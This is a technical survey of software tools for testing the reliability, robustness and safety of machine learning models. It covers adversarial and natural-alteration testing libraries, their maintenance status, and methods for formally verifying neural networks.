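# Tools for evaluating the reliability and safety of machine learning systems: what they cover and what they miss

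## What reliability and safety evaluation measures, and how its tools are classified

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Developers choose a general structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Hospitals use such models to read scans, banks use them to score loan applications, and carmakers use them to detect pedestrians. Evaluating a model's reliability and safety means collecting evidence about how often it goes wrong, under what conditions and with what consequences. Universities and companies have released many software tools for this, but each tool works only with certain models, data and tasks, so a team may not find one that suits its system.

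### Dependability, reliability, safety and robustness

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer engineering and predates the current wave of machine learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the scheme that many engineers still use. It defines dependability as the justified trust that a system will deliver its service. Under this scheme, a system deserves that trust if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Reliability and safety are attributes of dependability, as are availability and maintainability.

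Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives a similar definition, taken from an international standard, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk guidance. A classifier that gets 95% of a test set right has no reliability figure until someone specifies how long it must run and on what inputs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They say average accuracy on a benchmark measures only what a system is capable of.

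Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from a system's behaviour, including its failures. It is a property of the whole system more than of the model inside it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Briand, 2022) gives the example of a network that locates key points on a face, which a car might use to detect a drowsy driver. If the network misplaces one point, other points may serve the same purpose, in which case the car as a whole has not failed. Most evaluation tools test the model alone, so their results are evidence about safety only when combined with an argument about how the rest of the system handles wrong outputs.

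Terminology varies between papers, which matters when comparing what tools offer. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also treats safety as a property of the system, but it uses "dependability" much more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low.

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change in a specified way. The specification is essential because robustness to one kind of change is not evidence of robustness to every other kind (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*). For example, a test showing that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy under random noise of a stated strength does not show how accurate the classifier is in fog.

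An invented example shows how far these properties can diverge. Two pedestrian detectors for a car's emergency brake are each tested on 10,000 scenes. Detector A makes 10 errors, all missed pedestrians. Detector B makes 200, all brief braking for shadows. A is therefore right in 99.9% of scenes and B in 98%. If errors are independent, the chance of no errors in 100 scenes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90%, for A, and 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%, for B. A is clearly better on both accuracy and reliability.

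Safety reverses the order. Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure of risk:

risk ≈ P(violation) × expected severity of a violation

If a missed pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm and needless light braking counts as 1, the risk per scene is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for A and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for B, so the more accurate detector is fifty times as dangerous. Choosing these weights requires judgement. A smaller test could also hide the problem, because A would have a 37% chance of making no errors in 1,000 scenes. A detector that reports "no pedestrian" for every scene is perfectly robust to fog, since it loses no accuracy, but it is useless.

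### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Someone testing ordinary software usually has a specification of what the program should do and code that shows how it does it. Briand describes a learned model as having "neither specifications nor code". Nobody has written out, for example, what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The training examples stand in for the specification, and the model may learn a pattern from them that its designers never intended. Mohseni and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to specify such a model formally. They also cite an analysis of safety rules for car software in which about 40% of the usual methods did not apply to machine learning models.

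Measuring test coverage also works less well without readable code. Testers of ordinary programs measure the share of the code that their tests run, on the assumption that inputs which run through the same lines will behave alike. For neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units called neurons, researchers devised neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. The assumption does not hold for these networks, so a test set can activate nearly every neuron and still miss important errors. Briand reports work from 2019 that found only a weak correlation between neuron coverage and misclassification on natural inputs.

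Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever supplies the correct output to compare with the actual one. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call the lack of an oracle a particularly pernicious problem for machine learning systems, since people build them to answer questions whose answers they do not already have. Before release, a team can pay people to label test data by hand, which is slow and expensive. Once the model is in use, new inputs arrive without labels, and the true answer may come much later or never.

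Testers can partly get around this. They can add fog to an image that already has a label and keep the label, since a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. They can also use a simulator, which records the correct position of each pedestrian it places in a scene. For a model in use, there are only indirect signs of whether a prediction is correct, such as the confidence the model assigns to it or how much the input differs from the training data. Mohseni and colleagues point out that the probabilities a neural network attaches to its outputs do not fully represent its uncertainty, so a confident prediction can still be wrong.

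Results also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues observe that test data usually do not fully represent future data, and Pan and colleagues propose retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, data sources or connected software change.

### Model access

Whether a tool can evaluate a given system depends on five attributes: the access to the model it requires, the model types, input types and tasks it supports, and whether it works while the model is in use. A mismatch on any one of these rules the tool out. *AI Ethics Tool Landscape*, an open catalogue, already sorts tools by some of these attributes. It lets readers filter by task and data type, and distinguishes tools that work with any model from tools for one type.

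Access to a model comes in three levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the scores or probabilities behind an output, such as "pedestrian, 0.62" instead of "pedestrian". White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how a small change in an input or weight would alter the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques that become possible at each level. Its definition of grey-box access is broader than the one used here and can include some activations, but a limit at scores is easier to apply because a provider's interface either returns them or does not.

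| What the tool requires | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Black box: inputs and outputs | Test sets; hand-made attacks; attacks prepared on another model; automated search by trial and error |
| Grey box: also scores or probabilities | Searches guided by the scores; checks of whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy |
| White box: also weights, activations and gradients | Attacks that follow the gradient; study of the internal mechanism; further training to bring out hidden behaviour |
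| Training data, at any level | Checks of the data for errors and bias; comparison of new inputs with those the model learned from |

Access to training data is a separate requirement from access to the model. Casper and colleagues group training data with documentation and source code under "outside-the-box" access, while Briand gives training and test data their own level, the "data-box". The distinction matters in practice. A company may publish a model's weights but keep the data private, so outsiders have white-box access but nothing to compare new inputs with. A bank may hold the data itself but use a model that runs on a vendor's server. Some monitors need the data but almost nothing from the model. Other tools need both, such as those that compare a new input's activations with those of the training examples. Briand warns that third-party providers often don't guarantee access to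 either the training data or the model's internals.

A developer can also let outsiders run white-box tests on its machines without letting them copy the model's weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Whether an evaluator can use a tool can therefore depend as much on a contract as on the software.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods find failures that black-box methods miss. This is true for attacks and for studying a model's inner workings, but not for every task. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that a measure of how varied a set of test images is, computed without the model, was far better than white-box coverage criteria at revealing faults and took less computing time. The access a tool requires limits where it can be used, but has little bearing on how good it is.

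### Model type, input type, task and run-time support

The model types that matter most for choosing a tool are tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees; neural networks; reinforcement-learning policies, which choose actions and have learned from rewards; and language models, which are neural networks that produce text, listed separately because they have many tools of their own. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps and has no useful gradient, so gradient-based tools don't work on it even with full access to the model. Black-box tools more often work with any model because they use only its inputs and outputs.

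Input types include tables, images, text, time series and graphs (data about items and the links between them). The input type limits where a tool can be used because a "small change" means something different for each. A picture of a dog still shows a dog if its pixels are slightly brighter. A loan application has no equivalent of brightness, and changing its values may produce an impossible applicant, such as one with a negative age. In text, swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A tool written for images may run on a table without raising an error and report results based on impossible applicants.

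The task determines what counts as an error. In classification, where the model assigns a category, the output is right or wrong. Regression, where the model predicts a number, needs a tolerance, since an error of two degrees may be acceptable in a weather app but not in a reactor. An object detector can miss an object, invent one or put it in the wrong place. Text generation has many acceptable outputs, so there is no single correct one to check against. In control, where the model steers something over time, small errors can accumulate, and Briand notes that tests on single inputs do not capture this. Research long neglected control, and Zhang and colleagues found only one paper on testing reinforcement learning among the 144 they surveyed in 2019.

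Run-time support means that a tool can judge a model's behaviour in use, when the correct answers are unknown. It has three values: none, single inputs and batches. A tool that judges single inputs can hold back a doubtful prediction before anyone acts on it, if the tool is fast enough. A batch tool compares a group of recent inputs with earlier data, and may show that conditions have changed without showing which predictions are wrong. A tool that needs a label for every input has no run-time support, even if it is useful before release. In *Keep your Distance* (2022), a paper about the run-time monitor SafeML, the safety case for a system is expected to draw on checks from both development and use.

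### Tools, methods, benchmarks and checklists

In ordinary use, the word "tool" is too broad. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examines the catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which lists training courses, policy templates and checklists as tools alongside software libraries. All of these may help, but only the software can measure a model. In the narrower sense, a tool is reusable software with a documented interface that people other than its developers can apply to their own model.

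A method is a procedure described in a paper. It may come with code, but often that code only repeats the paper's own experiment. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) covered 37 papers, of which nine presented tools, and only three of those tools could be downloaded. Reusable tools still appear to be scarce. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub and rejected 317 of 334 candidates, including tutorials, loose scripts, datasets and packages that only reproduced one paper.

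A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. It allows comparison between models, but its inputs are not the ones a particular hospital or factory will meet. Benchmarks often come with software to run them, which blurs the boundary with tools. If that software accepts new models through a documented interface, it counts as a tool, and the benchmark is what it runs. A checklist is a set of questions for people to answer. It can show that a team considered the risk of fog, but not how the model behaves in fog.

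### Documented and demonstrated support

Support for a type of model or data is documented when a tool's developers state that the tool works with it, for example with images and tables, or with any classifier. Support is demonstrated when someone has run the tool on that type of model and data and reported the outcome. The evidence is stronger if that person did not write the tool.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares tools that judge, one input at a time, whether to trust a neural network's output. These tools first analyse the trained model together with labelled data, then check each new prediction as it appears. One works mainly for image models, and other researchers who evaluated it found that building the sub-models it needs is manual and very time-consuming. Another extracts rules from a trained model, an approach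 that in principle suits any type of input. The study describes it as promising for that reason, but was the first to try it for this purpose, so its suitability had not been tested before.

Most surveys record documented support, because running dozens of tools is laborious. In their GitHub study, Owotogbe and colleagues took each tool's functions from its documentation and related papers. Documentation can become outdated, because these tools depend on other software that keeps changing. Of the 28 tools in that study, 22 had received no update to their main code in the previous 180 days. Some of these may be finished and still work, but others may no longer run with current versions of the libraries they depend on, and researchers would have to run them to find out.

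The tools fall into seven families: libraries that test models with altered inputs, tools that prove properties of a model, toolkits that measure uncertainty, tools that estimate how often a model will fail, monitors that check a model while it runs, test harnesses for language models and AI agents, and platforms that combine several kinds of test. One table covers them all.

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
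|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Possible entries* | black, grey or white box | required or not | tree ensemble, neural network, reinforcement-learning policy, language model, any | tables, images, text, time series, graphs, any | classification, regression, object detection, control, text generation, any | none, single inputs, batches | documented or demonstrated |
| | | | | | | | |

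## Libraries that test models with altered inputs

These libraries measure robustness by experiment. A tester takes an input the model handles correctly, alters it within a stated limit and records whether the model's output changes. The alteration may be adversarial, meaning a person or program chose it to make the model fail, or natural, such as noise, blur, rain or a misspelling. The libraries automate the alterations, the repeated runs and the scoring. Several also include defences, such as routines that retrain a model on altered inputs.

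### Robust accuracy

Without a limit on how much an input can change, a tester could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat and count the new answer as an error. For images, libraries usually set this limit as a maximum distance between the original and altered pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An L∞ limit might let each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by up to 8.

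Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every alteration the limit allows. Take n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a model f, and for each input a set S(xᵢ) containing the input itself and all its permitted alterations. Then:

robust accuracy = (number of inputs for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) ÷ n

Each set includes the unaltered input, so any input the model gets wrong before alteration counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

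No test can try every alteration. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move up to 8 steps either way, the number of permitted images has about 3,780 digits. The libraries instead search for an alteration that causes an error. Finding one shows that the model can be made to fail on that input, but when a search finds none, a better search might still succeed.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 clean images, but only 610 after the strongest attack the tester tried has altered them. Its ordinary accuracy is 94%, and its true robust accuracy on these images is at most 61% and could be far lower. A second attack that leaves 640 images correctly classified looks weaker, but it may cause errors on 50 of the 610 that the model classified correctly under the first. The model then classifies only 560 images correctly under both attacks, which lowers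 the upper bound to 56%. Testers should therefore combine attacks image by image instead of reporting the strongest single attack. To get a lower bound as well, they need tools that prove properties of a model.

The 1,000 images are also a sample, so a result of 61% could easily be three percentage points higher or lower on another sample of the same size, even with the same model and attack.

### Searching with and without the gradient

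The fastest searches use the gradient. The tester defines a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer, and computes how L would change with each input value. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, then moves every value by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the network's layers, which requires the weights and activations, so these attacks need white-box access.

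Query-based searches only send inputs to the model and look at what comes back. With grey-box access, an attack can estimate the gradient by nudging one input value up and down by a small amount h and comparing the two losses, which it computes from the scores:

slope for value i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) ÷ 2h

Here eᵢ means "change only value i". Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) works this way. A full estimate for the small image above would take 6,144 queries, so in practice the attack samples some of the values. With black-box access, an attack can use only the model's label. BoundaryAttack starts from an input the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the model wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack is similar but uses the labels of nearby points to estimate which way to move.

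A gradient search can fail even when the model isn't robust. Some defences make the gradient close to zero or send it in random directions, so the search finds nothing and the model appears robust until someone tries an attack that doesn't depend on the gradient. AutoAttack, a small library for image classifiers, was built to address this problem and combines gradient-based attacks with one based on queries. Owotogbe and colleagues count four attacks in AutoAttack and 74 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a much broader library that began at IBM, but the number of attacks is a poor guide to how demanding a test is.

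Text needs a different kind of search because words, unlike numbers, can't be adjusted by small amounts. An attack can change letters, swap words or rewrite a sentence. Gradients can suggest which swap to try, but the attack still has to test the actual words. The altered text must also keep its meaning, or the original label no longer applies. Misspellings usually preserve meaning, but supposed synonyms may not, and automatic checks for similarity in meaning also make mistakes.

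### Natural alterations

Many systems face no attacker but still receive inputs degraded by fog, dirty lenses or typing errors. To test for this, a tester usually applies a chosen alteration to every input at a fixed strength, measures accuracy, and repeats the test at higher strengths to see where accuracy falls below an acceptable level. If the simulation is realistic, the result estimates accuracy under that condition, which is often what a buyer wants to know. The test does not search for the worst case, so it gives little information about what a determined attacker could do.

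The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, tests models on altered images. Its *v1.0.0* release notes list 27 alterations. Twelve change blur, noise, brightness, colour, contrast or sharpness, and eight simulate optical effects such as poor focus and camera shake. Four crop, shift, rotate or rescale the image, two add haze or water droplets, and an experimental one uses an image-generating model. According to NRTK's package page, some of the optical alterations come from a physical model of how a sensor captures light, so an engineer can enter a focal length or aperture and see how a camera that nobody has built yet would affect the results. Kitware (2026) describes the intended user as a test engineer who cannot see the model or its training data, so the toolkit needs only black-box access.

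The weak point of simulated alterations is their realism. In NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), the developers call the alterations "indicative rather than authoritative" and advise against using them for certification or as the only evidence about a model. As of February 2026, they had verified that the code applied each alteration correctly but were still collecting real degraded images to compare with the simulated ones. They also warn that adding blur and then noise may not reproduce what happens when both occur at once. The default settings assume ordinary colour photographs, so infrared and radar images need different settings.

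Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, compared simulated failures with real ones. Their system, ModelAuditor, uses a language model to ask where a medical image classifier will be used and to choose suitable alterations. They tried it on a skin cancer classifier with state-of-the-art results in a 2020 competition, and told ModelAuditor that rural clinics would photograph patients with smartphones. After modest changes in brightness, the classifier caught 47% of melanomas, down from 59%. On real photographs from another collection, a standard measure of how well the classifier separates malignant from harmless cases fell by more than 15%.

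That supports the general prediction that the classifier would do worse outside its training conditions, but it doesn't isolate brightness as the cause, since the real photographs also differed in framing and background. According to ModelAuditor's written report, the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but a classifier that catches 47% misses more than half. An audit cost less than $0.50 and took under ten minutes, but someone still has to check the text against the numbers.

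Altered images can also serve as training data. Kuhn and Buettner retrained models on the alterations that ModelAuditor recommended and recovered 15–25% of the performance lost under real changes in conditions. After such retraining, good results on the same alterations are weak evidence of reliability, because the model was trained on them. Kuhn and Buettner avoided this problem in their test on tissue slides by using images from a hospital that had contributed no training data.

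### Tables

Limits on how much an attack may change each pixel do not work for tables, because the columns of a table can have different scales and meanings. In a record of network traffic, one column may count bytes while another uses a number to identify the protocol. Adding 1 barely changes the byte count but can switch the record to a different protocol. Developers often turn a category into several columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. An attack written for images changes these columns as if they were pixels, so it may produce a connection that is 0.3 of one protocol and 0.4 of another, which could never occur.

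*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool built to avoid this. It offers two versions of the attacks designed for images. The unconstrained version leaves the altered record as it is, while the constrained version repairs it by rounding columns that must hold whole numbers and, in each group of columns that encodes a category, setting the highest value to 1 and the rest to 0. AURORA also includes A2PM, an attack designed for tables. The tester specifies which columns are categories and how far each number may move, so A2PM generates valid records from the start.

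Silva and colleagues tested a tree ensemble that classifies network connections as harmless or as one of several kinds of intrusion. The model used two numeric and two categorical features, and it classified 99.3% of 1,000 records correctly before any attack. The results below are for attacks that count as successful if the model gives any wrong answer.

| Attack | Constraints | Accuracy after attack | Predictions changed | Predictions changed, after AURORA's adjustment | Time for 1,000 records |
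|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | built in | 11.3% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 s |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | repaired afterwards | 57.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 196 s |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | none | 18.8% | 81.8% | 0.12% | 193 s |
| BoundaryAttack | repaired afterwards | 90.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 422 s |
| BoundaryAttack | none | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.1% | 420 s |
| ZOO | either | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | about 2 s |

ZOO found nothing, likely because a small change to the input usually leaves a tree ensemble's score unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. AURORA's one gradient-based attack could not run on this model.

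Without constraints, HopSkipJumpAttack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it did so with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. AURORA discounts such results. It measures how far the altered records are from the originals and compares that distance with a threshold T:

T = 2 × (number of categories) + sum of the absolute medians of the numerical columns

The 2 is there because switching a category changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Results within the threshold, T, count in full. Beyond T, the weight falls steadily to 0.1 at twice the threshold, after which it is T ÷ (20 × (x − T/2)), where x is the distance minus T. For the unconstrained attack, the distance was 147.22 and the threshold 4.03, so the weight was about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this weight gives the 0.12% in the table.

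The threshold tests realism only loosely. With two categories, 4 of the 4.03 comes from the categories alone, so an altered record can have a different protocol and a different connection state and still count in full. AURORA does not check whether that protocol and state can occur together, and Silva and colleagues list dependencies between columns as future work. It is also unclear whether a record with a new protocol still describes the same intrusion. If it doesn't, the original label is wrong and the model's new answer may be right.

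A separate problem is that AURORA's summary score, which runs from 0 to 100, in its standard form averages over all the attacks, including those that fail. On the valid attacks, the tree ensemble scored 65, which AURORA labels "robust", although A2PM alone had cut its accuracy to 11.3%. The worst-case version, which uses the most effective attack for each objective, was 13. With the unconstrained attacks, the two scores were 83 and 73, because the discount had removed most of the damage. Silva and colleagues present the second pair of scores as an example of how unsuitable attacks can make a weak model look safe. A team that reads only the average could draw the wrong conclusion even from valid tests. The worst-case score is closer to what robust accuracy measures.

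URET, another IBM library, takes a tester's list of the changes that are possible for a given kind of data and searches for a sequence of them that makes the model fail. This suits tables and other structured inputs, such as files that must still run after being altered. The result depends on the list, so someone who knows the data has to write it.

### How well the tools are maintained

The GitHub study by Owotogbe and colleagues gives the fullest picture of these libraries. They started with eleven toolboxes that Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene had compared in 2025 on community support, popularity and versatility, using documentation and repository data. From these they drew up 43 search terms, including general phrases, tool names and lines of code that load the tools. They searched only Python projects and looked at no more than the first ten results of each search. They added 17 of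 the 334 new candidates to the original eleven, for a total of 28 tools released between 2016 and 2025.

Thirteen of the 28 libraries target deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). Five target traditional machine learning models, four target models for processing text, and three target large language models. One library each targets graph models, models that combine images and text, and federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. No category is specifically for reinforcement-learning policies.

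Most of the tools deal only with adversarial robustness. Evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, make up 89.1% of the attacks the tools support. The rest include poisoning, which corrupts the training data; backdoors, which plant a hidden trigger; and extraction, which copies a model by querying it.

On 21 January 2026, five of the 28 tools were active: ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, which means only that nobody had added a commit (a recorded change to the code) to the project's main branch in the previous 180 days. The remaining tool, PromptBench, was archived, meaning that its owners had made it read-only. Of the eleven toolboxes in Agarwal and Nene's comparison, only ART was still active.

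Popularity did not predict activity. CleverHans had the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in the study, with more than 6,400, but its last commit was in 2023. The type of owner did not appear to predict activity either, though the numbers are small. Going by the study's list of projects, 20 tools came from universities, three of them active; seven came from companies, two of them active; and one came from an individual.

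Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long a tool stays active after its first commit. They left out the archived project and treated the five active ones as having lasted at least until the date of the study. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, and the estimated chance of still being active after five years was 30.42%. They also report a median of about 34.7 months. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the lower one measures time to the last commit and the higher one measures time until the project met the definition of inactive.

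A robustness library has to keep up with frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow and add new attacks, because these make old tests too easy. Of the maintenance records that matched the study's search terms, 320 concerned programming interfaces. Half of the closed records were closed in less than five days, but a minority took much longer, which raised the average to 54 days.

The study does not cover every tool, as its researchers acknowledge. Ranking results by stars favours well-known projects, and the search terms came from tools that were mostly about attacks. The 28 tools listed do not include NRTK, an openly licensed Python library on GitHub for this kind of testing. If the list has no tool for a particular test, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for tests that use natural alterations.

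### The main libraries compared

The table classifies AURORA and eight widely known or distinctive libraries. "Required" in the training data column means the tool needs the data the model learned from. All of the tools need test inputs, with labels if the tester wants to measure accuracy.

| Tool | Model access | Training data | Model types | Input types | Tasks | Run-time support | Basis for the entry |
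|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | black, grey or white box, depending on the attack | required for poisoning tests only | tree ensembles, neural networks, other traditional models | images, tables, audio, video | classification, object detection, generation | none for the tests; some detectors for single inputs | documented |
| Foolbox | black or white box, depending on the attack | not required | neural networks | mainly images | classification | none | documented |
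| TextAttack | mostly black or grey box; white box for some attacks | not required | language models and other text models | text | classification, some text generation | none | documented |
| AutoAttack | white box for the full set of attacks | not required | neural networks | images | classification | none | documented |
| URET | black or grey box | not required | any | any for which the tester can define changes | classification | none | documented |
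| LLMart | white box | not required | language models | text | text generation | none | documented |
| SecML-Torch | mainly white box | not required for evasion tests | neural networks | mainly images | classification | none | documented |
| NRTK | black box | not required | any | still images | classification, object detection | none | documented |
| AURORA | black or grey box; white box for one attack | a representative sample of records | any classifier | tables | classification | none | demonstrated by its developers on one tree ensemble |

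ART has by far the widest range. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) already listed decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and Gaussian processes alongside neural networks. ART's documentation states that the library supports all data types, but that does not mean every attack suits every type of data or model.

LLMart and TextAttack both work on text. TextAttack mostly alters existing inputs, such as product reviews, and checks whether a classification changes. LLMart uses the gradient to find text that pushes a language model towards a particular output. Test harnesses check more broadly what language models do.

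The libraries lack run-time support because computing robust accuracy requires labels. A tester could still alter a live input and see whether the prediction changes, and AURORA's count of changed predictions needs no labels. This would show that a prediction is fragile, but not that it is wrong. It would also be slow with some attacks, such as BoundaryAttack, which took about 0.4 seconds per record on a model with only four features.

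The next table gives the state of each project. The second column comes from the study by Owotogbe and colleagues.

| Tool | Status on 21 January 2026 | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | active | last code update in December 2025, as of June 2026 |
| Foolbox | inactive | no commits in the year to June 2026 |
| TextAttack | inactive | last commit in 2025 |
| AutoAttack | inactive | last commit in 2023 |
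| URET | inactive | last commit in 2024 |
| LLMart | active | last commit in 2025 |
| SecML-Torch | active | last commit in 2025 |
| NRTK | not in the study | version 1.1.0 available in November 2026 |
| AURORA | not in the study | introduced in a 2026 paper |

ART's status may already have changed. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page gives the repository's last update as 12 December 2025, and OpenTrain, a site that tracks code for research papers, showed no newer one on 9 June 2026. Under the study's 180-day rule, ART would have become inactive within days of the June check unless someone added a commit. The newest version in Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listing that month was 1.20.1. This evidence is too weak to call ART abandoned, but it shows how much the "inactive" label depends on the day of the count.

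Its documentation is also out of date. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version added support for newer YOLO object detectors and dropped two older frameworks, MXNet and TensorFlow 1. ART's documentation page still lists MXNet as supported, so someone who relied on it would install the current version and find that it no longer works with their MXNet model.

People keep using inactive tools such as Foolbox. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, recorded 13,827 monthly downloads of Foolbox in June 2026, more than two years after its last release. The project's automated tests specify PyTorch 1.10.1, released in 2021, so a team would need to check that the library runs with a current version.

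Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses such a tool to gather evidence about a model record the exact version or commit, the date, the settings and the versions of the surrounding software. Without these, another team can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the tool.

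## Tools that prove properties of a model

A verifier can prove that no input in a given set causes an error, whereas an attack that finds no error does not prove that none exists. The verifier takes a trained model, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. For example, the set might contain every image within a stated L∞ distance of a test image, and the property might be that "pedestrian" keeps the highest score.

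The verifier then reports that the property holds for the whole set, returns a counterexample, or reports "unknown", often because it ran out of time. A counterexample is an input from the set that breaks the property, which anyone can check by running the model on it.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a definite answer. A verifier that is sound but incomplete will sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

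Proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which attacks cannot. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that got 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs right. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier would still be right on 66.0% of the photographs if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. The classifier's robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%. The range for a wider version of the network was 60.3% to 74.6%. Because the two ranges overlap, the verifier could not show which network was more robust, even with 1,000 seconds per photograph.

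### Bounds and case splitting

A very small network shows why proofs are difficult. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons that apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At most one of the two terms can be positive, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂ and always lies between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a range for each step from the ranges before it:

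x₁ − x₂ is in [−1, 1], and so is x₂ − x₁

each ReLU is therefore in [0, 1]

y is therefore in [0, 2]

The computed range contains the true range, so the method is sound. But it cannot prove the property y ≤ 1.5, although the property is true, because the last step adds the two neurons' maxima as if both neurons could reach 1 at once.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property. However, each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may need its own split, so n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which computes bounds first, splits only where the bounds are too loose, and drops each case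 once it is proved.

Splitting the input ranges also works here. Cutting each range in half gives four boxes, and interval bounds prove y ≤ 1 in all of them. This suits models with few inputs, since halving every range once for an image with 3,072 values would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Another remedy is to replace the intervals with straight lines that record how each neuron depends on the inputs. Write z for x₁ − x₂. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so:

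y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z terms cancel, and the property follows without any splitting. For the lower bound, any line αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 never rises above ReLU(z). Using the same slope for both neurons gives y ≥ αz − αz = 0, which is exact. Using a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives only y ≥ z, which can be as low as −1. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to adjust these slopes (the α in its name) and includes the case splits in the linear bounds (the β).

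Linear bounds are rarely exact in a deep network, and they take up a lot of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies graphics processor (GPU) memory as the practical limit, because standard implementations keep all the weights and line coefficients on one device. The paper adapts techniques from the training of large models to split this data across devices.

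PyRAT and another verifier, CORA, mainly use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several fixed directions. Neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so opposite effects can cancel, as the z terms did above.

### Results of the 2026 competition

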